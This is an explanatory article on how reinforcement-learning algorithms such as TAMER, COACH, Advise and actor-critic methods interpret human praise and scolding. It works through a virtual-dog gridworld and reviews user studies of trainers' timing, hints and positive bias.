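# Whether human evaluative feedback fits the assumptions of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and how to test it

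## What is evaluative feedback, and why might it differ from reward?

People can train a computer program much as they train a dog, by praising or scolding it after it acts. Researchers call this evaluative feedback. A person (the trainer) signals how good or bad the behaviour of an agent (the learner) was, without showing it the right behaviour. The learner may be a robot, a game character or a language model. Most programs that learn this way use methods from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. To use those methods, a designer has to decide which mathematical quantity praise and blame represent, and there are several candidates.

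*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task that makes the candidates easy to compare. A person trains a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, the door to the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are a garden. The trainer wants the dog to walk up the left edge and then along the top to the door, staying out of the garden. After each step, the trainer moves a slider to any point between a mild electric shock and a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between.

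### The dog's problem in numbers

Each tile is a state. The tiles on the path are A (the start), B, C, D and E (the door). An action is a step to a neighbouring tile, and the grid allows 24 combinations of tile and step. The dog chooses its actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The trainer wants the dog to learn the target policy, which is to go up from A and B and right from C and D.

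Leave the trainer out for a moment and suppose that a programmer fixes the rewards: 10 for entering the door, −4 for stepping onto a garden tile, 0 for anything else. The dog's return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the dog following the path from A receives nothing for three steps and then 10, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The dog could also reach the door in four steps by going right, up, up and right, but that route crosses two garden tiles and has a return of −4 − 3.6 + 0 + 7.29 = −0.31.

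The action value Q(s, a) is the return the dog can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the dog chooses each action. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the general formulas, which also average over uncertain outcomes. The dog's steps always succeed, so here they reduce to

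Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) and V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a),

where s′ is the tile on which the dog lands. Researchers call the whole package of states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor a Markov decision process.

On tile B, a half-trained dog goes up half the time and right, into the garden, the other half; everywhere else it takes the best step. Going up from B has an action value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Going right gives an immediate reward of −4 but still leads to the door two steps later, so its action value is −4 + 8.1 = 4.1. The state value of B is the average of the two, 6.1.

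The advantage compares an action with what the dog's current policy would achieve on average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For the half-trained dog, going up has an advantage of 8.1 − 6.1 = 2, and going right has an advantage of −2. Once the dog always goes up, the state value of B rises to 8.1, so the advantage of going up drops to zero.

| What the number measures on tile B | Going up | Going right, into the garden |
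|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −4 |
| Action value | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Advantage, half-trained dog | 2 | −2 |
| Advantage, fully trained dog | 0 | −4 |

Evaluative feedback can differ from both reward and action value. A trainer might praise the step up, whose reward is zero, or scold the step into the garden, whose action value is positive. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains the gap between reward and value with a jar of honey. Eating the honey is rewarding, while opening the jar is valuable only because of what comes next. Praise on tile B could be a reward in itself, or a sign that the door lies this way. It could also mean that the step was correct, or better than last time.

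### Judging, showing and telling

The trainer could teach the dog in other ways. In a demonstration, the trainer performs the task, perhaps by steering the dog along the path. In an instruction, the trainer tells the dog the next step before the dog takes it. Like a scolding, a correction comes after the action, but it includes the right action, as in "you should have gone up". Researchers use these terms loosely. Najar and Chetouani found that some papers use "feedback" for corrections, and others use "advice" for evaluations or even demonstrations.

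These signals differ in how much information they give the learner. From tile B the dog can go up, right or down. A correction shows the dog which step is correct, whereas a scolding for going right leaves two possibilities, up and down. Even that inference is safe only if the trainer scolds every step that departs from the target policy and no others.

However, evaluation requires less skill from the trainer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. An earlier survey by the same group, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), describes a 2018 experiment in which the learner came to outperform its trainers, who also attempted the task themselves.

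The simplest form of evaluative feedback is a pair of buttons, which the learner records as +1 and −1, with 0 when the trainer presses neither. A slider also allows values in between, though people may not use most of them. On the dog trainers' slider, which ran from −1 to 1, 79% of responses fell within 0.05 of one of the five marked points. Spoken feedback must first be converted into a number. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that classifies the sentiment of a remark as −1, 0 or +1.

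Ratings often cover a longer stretch of behaviour. In the human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of up to 200 steps because the researchers had found 50-step clips too short to judge. In a comparison, the trainer watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. To use that answer, the learner needs a preference model, which is a formula for the probability of each choice. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues treats comparisons as a separate category. Metz and colleagues count them as relative rather than absolute evaluation, which is the more useful grouping here because the trainer still judges behaviour without showing the right behaviour.

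All these forms remain in use. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 robotics publications from 2020 to 2025. The feedback in them included preferences, ratings, corrections, demonstrations and speech, sometimes in combination.

### Why a trainer is not a reward function

The programmer's rewards never change. Stepping into the garden always gives a reward of −4, whoever is watching. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a reward function, which belongs to a particular environment, from evaluative advice, which comes from an observer.

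Reward is a function r(s, a) of the state and the action, but a trainer also remembers what happened earlier. In the 2019 model by Ho and colleagues, the trainer's response to a step can depend on the whole history of the interaction, h, so feedback is better written f(s, a, h). Metz and colleagues would also include the trainer's state, such as their knowledge and exhaustion. A trainer can then praise a step in the morning but give no response to the same step from the same tile in the afternoon.

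Some of this variation comes from reaction time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a trainer's praise would reach it about 6 to 24 decisions late.

Trainers' expectations are harder to correct for. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), participants believed they were training a dog, but the experimenters had scripted its behaviour in advance. Participants' estimates of the dog's ability followed the script closely, with a mean correlation of 0.93, and they gave less praise for correct steps as the dog improved. They may have come to expect more of it, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue could also explain why trainers give less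 feedback as training goes on.

A person's feedback also changes as a robot learns from it, because the person responds to the robot's new behaviour. Unlike the output of a reward function, feedback can even depend on how researchers collect it. In a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should move around people, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback captured participants' sense of safety better when participants chose when to give it than when the system asked for it.

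Human feedback also differs from something like the prick of a thorn because a person gives it for a purpose. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues describe a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing clearly after graduation, when the praise stops. If the praise had worked only as a reward, the habit should have faded, as an animal stops taking a path that no longer leads to honey. They conclude that people treat praise as information about the value of their actions. The argument is weaker for machines, because a programmer can switch learning off when the trainer leaves. But a trainer who is used to people understanding their feedback may well expect a program to understand it too.

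Intended messages also vary in subject. The trainer who scolds the dog in the garden may object to that one step, to where the dog seems to be heading, or to any walking on flowerbeds. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a similar range (a particular action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference, a boundary) and warns against treating these signals as interchangeable.

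Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can still treat feedback as reward if the trainer's responses stay constant and the trainer intends the learner to maximise them. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has had some success. The prevailing view, however, is that human feedback is not the reward of a Markov decision process. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this recognition the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive training. It remains an open question what the feedback is instead.

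### Three separate questions

Only observation of real trainers can show when people praise, scold or stay silent, and what makes them change. An algorithm's assumptions about feedback are mathematical, and anyone can identify them by checking whether its update rule uses the feedback as a reward, an advantage or a label for correct actions. Testing whether a mismatch between trainers' behaviour and these assumptions harms learning requires a learner, a task and a stream of feedback.

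Research often treats these questions as one, although answering one does not settle the others. Suppose the dog's trainer gives 0.5 for each step along the path towards the door and 1 for going in, and stays silent when the dog steps back. A learner on tile C treats this feedback as reward, with γ = 0.9. Moving right twice takes it into the house and ends the episode, for a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Pacing between C and D forever gives it 0.5 on every second step, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63, so the learner never enters the house. A loop like this, which returns to its starting state with a net gain in feedback, is called a positive cycle.

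If the discount factor γ is zero and the trainer behaves as before, the learner still mistakes feedback for reward but considers only the next response. It takes the praised step each time and goes straight to its destination. As Ho and colleagues noted in 2015, treating feedback as reward and treating it as a mark of correctness lead to different behaviour only if the learner gives enough weight to the future.

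Good results with human trainers are weak evidence that an algorithm's assumption is true, because the algorithm may work well even if the assumption is wrong. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) criticise the field, including their own work, for showing almost exclusively that some method helps, and seldom where or why a kind of guidance works.

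Experimenters can use a simulated trainer, a program that gives feedback in place of a person, to isolate whether feedback that breaks an algorithm's assumptions harms learning, because they know exactly what each signal means. MacGlashan's group ran such tests in 2017. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote that whether the algorithms converged in those tests depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind each one assumed. The tests don't show which kind real people give. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how automated teachers differ from human ones, and that a method tuned on automated teachers may need changing for people. Zhang and colleagues also warn that human feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the experimenter's instructions, so there may be no single human pattern to copy.

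## What do the algorithms assume about the person?

Every algorithm that learns from evaluative feedback has an update rule, a formula that turns each signal into a change in behaviour. Any such rule implies an assumption about what the trainer means by the signal. Since 2000, designers have mostly treated feedback as a reward to collect, as a label on the latest action, or as fallible evidence that the action was right.

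### Feedback as reward

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members chat and act by typing commands. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let Cobot take an action of its own every few minutes. It chose from nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two people, starting a word game or staying quiet. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted hugs and spankings as feedback, but gave them less weight.

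Cobot credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to its most recent one. Standard reinforcement-learning rules then passed some of that credit back to earlier actions, because Cobot's goal was to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. It kept separate estimates for each user and mixed the resulting policies for the users in the room, which prevented a few enthusiastic trainers from determining all of its behaviour.

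Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and collected 3,171 instances of feedback from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. One user supplied 594 of these, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose a word game called a roll call 99% of the time. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even from users whose tastes it had learned. In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, this would mean that the learner was getting worse, but Cobot's average fell because satisfied users had stopped responding.

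Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) also used feedback as reward, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner controlled the elbow and wrist of a simulated artificial arm, choosing new joint speeds for every 5 milliseconds of recorded muscle signals. A person watched the arm and pressed one key to give a reward of +0.5 or another to give −0.5. If they pressed neither, the reward was 0.

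The algorithm is an actor-critic, which has two parts. The critic estimates the state value V, and after each step it computes how far the outcome differed from its forecast:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the trainer's feedback. If δ is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises V(s) by a fraction of δ, and the actor, which chooses the actions, becomes more likely to repeat the step. The actor in this study drew each joint speed from a bell curve, so a positive δ moved the centre of the curve towards the speed just used.

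Under this rule, if the critic predicts praise and none comes, δ is negative and the action becomes less likely. Pilarski and colleagues saw this as an advantage because when a trainer stops rewarding a movement, the errors grow, the bell curve widens and the arm tries new movements. That makes sense if the trainer has changed their mind. But Cobot's users stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied, and the formula gives the same δ in both cases. Pilarski and colleagues did warn that prolonged inconsistency from the trainer could degrade a good policy.

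The rule also assumes that feedback arrives promptly. To allow for human reaction time, the learner added a fraction of the previous step's reward to each new one. But the formula as printed carries over only 1% per step, so a reward of 0.5 from a key press shrinks to 0.005 after 5 milliseconds of recording. The discount factor of 0.99 applies to every 5-millisecond step, so a reward half a second ahead keeps only 37% of its weight. The arm still followed its target positions for most of the test, after less than ten minutes of training.

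### Feedback as a label

A reinforcement learner that wins or loses a game must work out which of its many moves were responsible, which is called the credit-assignment problem. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a human trainer removes most of this problem. An attentive trainer can consider the long-term effects of an action and respond within a few seconds. The response already reflects the trainer's view of the consequences, so the learner does not need to add up future feedback.

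Their algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that the trainer has a function H(s, a), which gives the feedback for action a in state s. The learner builds an estimate of it, Ĥ. In the simplest version, which stores one number for each state and action, a signal h changes the estimate as follows:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)].

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new signal. The learner then takes the action with the highest Ĥ. Practical versions describe each state by a set of features, so feedback in one state also affects predictions in similar ones. Ĥ can differ from H as long as it ranks the actions in the same order.

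TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer might not be paying attention, or might have left, satisfied with the result. They also found that the learner rarely needed to try actions at random, because scolding lowers the feedback it predicts for a bad action until it predicts better feedback for another. This way of finding better actions fails if the trainer does not know about the best one.

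Delayed feedback causes little trouble in a slow task such as Tetris, where the learner placed less than one piece per second. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acts about every 0.15 seconds. For this task, TAMER assumed that each signal referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If praise arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

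Nine people trained programs that played Tetris, which cleared an average of 66 lines by their third game. No earlier method had learned so fast, though some reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. These scores show that people could train the programs, but they do not test whether H exists. Knox and Stone considered it "impractical to impossible" to measure performance against H and used the game's own score instead.

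H can be interpreted in different ways. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues read it as roughly the action value under the trainer's target policy. That fits the idea that feedback already accounts for an action's consequences, and it explains why H should stay the same while the learner improves. Taken literally, though, it would oddly require the trainer to praise the dog for stepping from tile B into the garden, only less than for the step up, because the dog still reaches the door and the action value is 4.1. TAMER needs only the ranking of the actions, which stays the same if the trainer scolds the dog for stepping into the garden.

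*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple estimate with a neural network that learned from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Nine trainers each gave feedback for 15 minutes, and in six cases the program ended up bowling better than its trainer. The assumption about the delay between action and feedback had to change because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. A window of 0.2 to 4 seconds therefore worked better than a distribution based on faster reactions.

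Deep TAMER also relies more on the trainer's consistency than the original TAMER does. The original learns from each signal once, so newer feedback can gradually override older feedback. Warnell and colleagues stored every signal, typically about 1,000 per session, and trained the network on random samples from the whole store. If a trainer became stricter during the session, the early, lenient signals would keep influencing the network.

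### Feedback as evidence

TAMER tries to predict how much praise an action will get. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, instead estimated the probability that an action is right. In their algorithm, Advise, the trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. For every action in every state, the learner keeps a count, Δ, of the "right" labels minus the "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

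C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Each "right" label multiplies the odds in favour of the action by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same number. If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. A "wrong" label then brings it back to 0.8. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than chance, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many the trainer gives.

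This version allows several actions in a state to be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer had only one right action in mind, so that praise for one action counts against the others. The learner then gives each action the weight

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

and divides by the total to get a probability for each action. Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner that receives rewards from the game. To choose an action, it multiplies the probabilities from the feedback by those from the game.

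Zhang and colleagues group Advise with the methods that use feedback as reward. Griffith and colleagues rejected that description, and Advise's formula supports their view, because it depends only on the labels for actions in the current state and not on any feedback that might follow.

They tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose errors and silences they could control. Advise always did about as well as a learner without feedback, or better, while rival methods that first converted feedback into a reward sometimes did worse. But Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues cautioned that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is scarce.

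Advise's formula assumes that the trainer's errors are random, so experiments with a program that errs at random do not test that assumption. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objected that the experiments had used no human trainers and called for new ones that did. At least one already existed, a 2015 study described by Zhang and colleagues in which people used Advise to train a program to play Pac-Man.

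### The same feedback, three different steps

The dog on the three-by-three grid can show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose it is on the centre tile, which is part of the garden. Going up or left returns it to the path, while going right or down keeps it among the flowers. On the trainer's slider, scolding is −0.5, praise is 0.5 and treats are 1. The trainer responds to six steps and puts the dog back on the centre tile after each of the last five:

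1. From the garden tile below the door, the dog goes up into the house. The trainer gives it treats (+1).
2. From the centre tile, it goes up. The trainer praises it (+0.5).
3. It goes left. The trainer praises it faintly (+0.25).
4. It goes left again and gets the same faint praise (+0.25).
5. It goes down. The trainer scolds it (−0.5).
6. It goes right. The trainer is looking elsewhere and stays silent.

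All estimates start at zero. To keep the arithmetic short, the actor-critic and TAMER use a step size of 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. The actor-critic keeps one preference per action and adds δ to it, with γ = 0.9. Advise uses C = 0.8 and only the sign of each signal, and it receives no game rewards.

For the actor-critic, the treats give the tile below the door a value of 1. The praise for going up gives a δ of 0.5 and raises the value of the centre tile to 0.5. The first faint praise is below this forecast, so δ is −0.25 and the dog becomes less likely to go left, although the trainer approved. The second faint praise matches the new forecast of 0.25 and changes nothing. The scolding gives a δ of −0.75 and lowers the value of the centre tile to −0.5. Finally, the step to the right gets no feedback because the trainer missed it, but it leads to the tile worth 1, so δ = 0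 + 0.9 × 1 − (−0.5) = 1.4, the largest boost of any step.

TAMER stores the latest signal for each action and makes no update for the silent step. Advise counts two positive signals for left, one for up, none for right and one negative signal for down. With C = 0.8, each extra positive signal multiplies an action's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the weights for left, up, right and down are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 : ¼.

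| Step from the centre tile | Feedback | Actor-critic: preference | TAMER: Ĥ | Advise: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the path | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Left, to the path | +0.25, twice | −0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Down, in the garden | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 1% |
| Right, in the garden | silence | 1.4 | 0 | 5% |
| Most likely next step | | Right | Up | Left |

The actor-critic sends the dog through the flowers towards the treats. Its exact preferences depend on the order of the steps, but it would make the same choice if the steps were repeated many times, because going right has the highest action value (0.9, against 0.5 for going up). TAMER picks the step that received the most positive feedback, and Advise picks the step that the trainer approved most often. TAMER interprets the trainer's 0.5 and 0.25 best if they were deliberate. But if the trainer meant to scold the step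 up and moved the slider the wrong way, Advise makes the better choice.

### The assumptions side by side

MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) in 2017. It uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage. SABL resembles Advise but also estimates how often a particular trainer rewards and punishes.

| Algorithm | What the number means | Stable over time? | Depends on the learner's policy? | What silence means | How it handles delay | How it models errors | Are all trainers alike? |
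|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Reward | Yes | No | Zero reward | Credits the latest action, then passes some credit back | No model | No, separate estimates for each user |
| Actor-critic of Pilarski and colleagues | Reward | Yes | No | Zero reward | Carries a small remnant of each signal forward | No model | One trainer at a time, same settings |
| TAMER | Label that includes consequences | Roughly, can follow slow changes | No | Nothing, no update | Spreads credit over recent steps | No model, new signals correct old ones | Learns H for each trainer, same delay for all |
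| Advise | Evidence that the action is right | Yes | No | Nothing, no update | Does not handle it | Each label is correct with probability C | Same fixed C for all |
| COACH | Advantage | No | Yes | Nothing, no update | Looks back a fixed number of steps, with a fading trace | Errors must average out | Same delay for all |
| SABL | Evidence that the action is right | Yes | No | Evidence, depending on the trainer | No model | Labels are probabilistic | No, estimates each trainer's habits |

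Under TAMER, Advise and COACH, a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback because silence doesn't undo what the agent has been taught. To preserve good behaviour with an actor-critic, the trainer has to keep praising it or switch learning off.

### Claims about people and conveniences

The designers did not believe all the assumptions in the table. Isbell and colleagues wrote that LambdaMOO "clearly violated" many standard assumptions, including that rewards are stable. They knew that people grew bored with Cobot's jokes and that some people punished it for things it had done outside the learning experiment. They used reinforcement learning anyway and treated the misdirected feedback as noise.

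Knox and Stone called H "a moving target" because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could follow gradual change. They also assumed that each signal refers to a single action. They admitted that this would sometimes be wrong, but expected little harm because TAMER spreads the credit over several recent steps.

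Griffith and colleagues assumed a single right action for convenience. Where their games had several equally good actions, they changed the game to fit the assumption by adding a 10-point penalty to all but one. They left the problem of delay for later work and doubted that a fixed C would be enough for real people.

An algorithm can fail because of an assumption about people that its designers never believed. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession that added up to a large signal. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then moved forward. The single reward was smaller than Ĥ, TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback, had predicted, so the update lowered the estimate for staying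 still below the estimate for moving forward. The trainer meant the reward as approval, but TAMER treats a smaller reward as a sign of a worse action.

Other assumptions are claims about people that observation could prove wrong. TAMER never credits an action less than 0.2 seconds old, a limit Knox and Stone based on published measurements of human reaction times. Deep TAMER's four-second window suits the trainers that Warnell and colleagues watched, who wanted to see the bowling pins fall, but it may not suit another game. COACH assumes that people judge an action against the learner's current behaviour, and SABL assumes that trainers differ in how they use silence.

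In designing Advise, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer knows the right action but sometimes gives the wrong signal at random. Under that assumption, more labels always help in the long run. But a trainer who is mistaken about the best route will give the same wrong label every time, so Δ will grow and Advise will assign a higher and higher probability to the wrong action being right.

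TAMER's most important assumption is that a trainer judges the latest action or two with the consequences in mind. Without it, there would be no reason to ignore future feedback. Knox and Stone argued for this assumption but did not observe what trainers were responding to. In 2009, they wrote that TAMER might need changing when the trainer cannot see part of the behaviour or when the behaviour's results take a long time to appear. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, their 2010 paper, repeats the condition that the trainer must be attentive. It was written for a conference demonstration in which audience members could train the program by remote control.

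## Is feedback only a verdict on the action just taken?

TAMER and Advise both treat a signal as a judgement of something the learner has already done. Before Knox and Stone's 2009 paper, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had watched real trainers to find out whether people's feedback suits a standard reinforcement learner. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so, and they reported the work in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006).

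### A robot that learns to bake

The learner was Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and sent Sophie back to the start.

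Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from rewards, with a discount factor of 0.75. Trainers sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up for positive or down for negative, and Sophie kept acting while they did so. Trainers could also click on an object before dragging, to show that the reward was about that object. The software recorded the object only so that the researchers could learn what trainers meant, and the algorithm treated all rewards alike.

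Eighteen people took part. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all beginners. The experimenters told them that they could only send Sophie feedback, not instructions. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how well Sophie then baked alone. All but one taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, which some of the analyses leave out.

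### Feedback on the next action

If trainers had used the object rewards as feedback, they would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. But eight people gave that object fewer than half of their object rewards. In interviews, many participants said they had been pointing out what Sophie should use next.

Thomaz and colleagues also examined a case they considered unambiguous, in which Sophie faced the shelf and the trainer rewarded an empty bowl or tray standing on it. The reward could not be praise for progress, because leaving the bowl or tray there was not a step in baking a cake. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards. A trainer who rewards the bowl probably wants Sophie to pick it up, but Q-learning credits the reward to Sophie's last action, such as turning towards the shelf.

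The interface may have encouraged these hints. The instructions said that clicking on an object would tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which could apply as easily to suggesting an action as to judging one. Some participants said they never understood what object rewards were for. The measure also leaves out ordinary rewards, which had no object attached, so it cannot show how many of those were meant to guide future actions.

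In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave trainers a separate channel for guidance and tested it in a second user study. Trainers could right-click on an object to suggest that Sophie use it next, which influenced Sophie's choice of action, and they could still give feedback by dragging the mouse. Thomaz (2006) reports in the doctoral thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that, with this guidance, Sophie learned in fewer actions and attempts, failed less often, succeeded sooner and spent less time in states irrelevant to the task.

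This does not prove that hints in the reward channel had been slowing Sophie down. A suggestion gives the learner information that a reward doesn't, so guidance could help even if trainers had never given hints through rewards. Thomaz also had an expert train 20 agents by a strict procedure, with and without guidance, and guidance still helped. An expert following a fixed procedure has little reason to give hints through rewards, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the extra information.

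While informally testing TAMER, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) also saw people give feedback on actions that the learner had not yet taken. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, they compared this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street but has not yet done anything wrong. They adapted TAMER for a humanoid robot called Nexi, which announced its next movement aloud while performing the current one. The trainer had one pair of buttons for the current movement and another for the announced one. A negative signal for an announced movement lowered TAMER's estimate for that movement, so the robot could learn to avoid a mistake without making it. When they published the design, they had not yet compared this version with the original.

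People may not think of feedback as a complete way to teach, either. In a 2011 experiment by Kaochar and colleagues, which Knox's group later summarised, people taught a fake agent and could use feedback, demonstrations, examples of concepts and tests. No one taught by feedback alone, and most of those who gave feedback did so only after testing the agent.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, used no buttons. They showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. After each video, they asked participants how they would help the robot learn. The 204 answers included positive and negative feedback on past and expected behaviour, corrections, demonstrations, facts about the task and decisions to hold back. Some participants wanted to redesign the robot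 or remove some of the vases it might break. These answers describe what people would like to do, and one investigator did most of the coding, but they suggest that the hints in the kitchen were not just a result of its unusual interface.

### Which action does a late signal refer to?

Even when trainers mean to judge a past action, they respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after it, so a learner that acts quickly has to work out which action they meant.

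TAMER spreads the credit from feedback over recent actions, and COACH assumes that feedback arrives after a fixed delay. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, in which the learner pauses after every step to give the trainer time to respond.

Suppose the dog on the three-by-three grid takes four steps a second. It goes up from A to B, right into the garden, up to D and right into the house. The trainer always responds half a second, or two steps, after the event, so the scolding for entering the garden (−1) arrives just as the dog reaches the house. The praise for reaching the house (+1) arrives half a second later.

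The learner uses TAMER's method with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so each step receives the following share of the credit, c:

c = (seconds of the step that fall inside the window) / 0.6.

The step into the garden took place 0.5 to 0.75 seconds before the scolding. All 0.25 seconds of it fall inside the window, so its share is 0.25/0.6, or 42%. The last step ended just as the scolding came, so only 0.05 seconds of it fall inside, and its share is 8%. According to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), TAMER combines several signals into a label for a step by multiplying each signal by the step's share and adding the results.

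| Step | Share of the scolding | Share of the praise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from A to B | 8% | 0% | −0.08 |
| Right from B into the garden | 42% | 0% | −0.42 |
| Up from the garden to D | 42% | 8% | −0.33 |
| Right from D into the house | 8% | 42% | +0.33 |

The other half of the praise falls on the time after the dog arrived, when it had stopped walking. The step into the garden rightly gets the lowest label, but the step back onto the path gets almost as much blame. The first step, which was correct, also gets a little blame.

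More training will correct the label for the first step, because the dog will often go up from A without entering the garden afterwards. The label for the step out of the garden is harder to correct. The dog can reach the centre tile only by walking onto the flowers, so unless it stops there for a while, a scolding for walking on the flowers will keep also counting against the step that leaves them.

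*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes another version of TAMER that reduces this problem. The learner predicts the signal instead of dividing it up. Its prediction is the sum of its estimates Ĥ for the recent steps, each weighted by its share, and it corrects the estimates only for the part of the signal it failed to predict. If Ĥ is already −1 for entering the garden and zero for the other steps, the learner predicts −0.42. Only the remaining −0.58 of the scolding changes the estimates, so Ĥ for the step back to the path falls less.

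If COACH's fixed delay were set to two steps, it would correctly assign the scolding to the step into the garden. But if the trainer took 0.75 seconds to respond, the signal would arrive one step later, and COACH would assign it to the step back to the path. MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer choose how quickly COACH's trace fades, because a trainer may want to judge either a single movement or a longer series of them.

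Real feedback delays vary with the trainer's concentration and the difficulty of the situation. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports experiments in which randomly delayed feedback could make learning worse than it was without feedback if the algorithm treated the feedback as immediate.

The algorithm proposed in *DQN-TAMER* allows for delayed feedback, and it succeeded even when the actual delays followed a different pattern from the one it assumed. An approximate delay pattern may therefore be good enough, which helps because researchers have done little to find out which pattern fits people best.

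None of these methods can handle feedback about what the learner is about to do. If the trainer scolds the dog for turning towards the garden, the window covers only what the dog did before turning, so the methods assign the penalty to steps that were correct.

### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of the rewards that participants gave Sophie were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that Sophie had simply earned more praise by improving.

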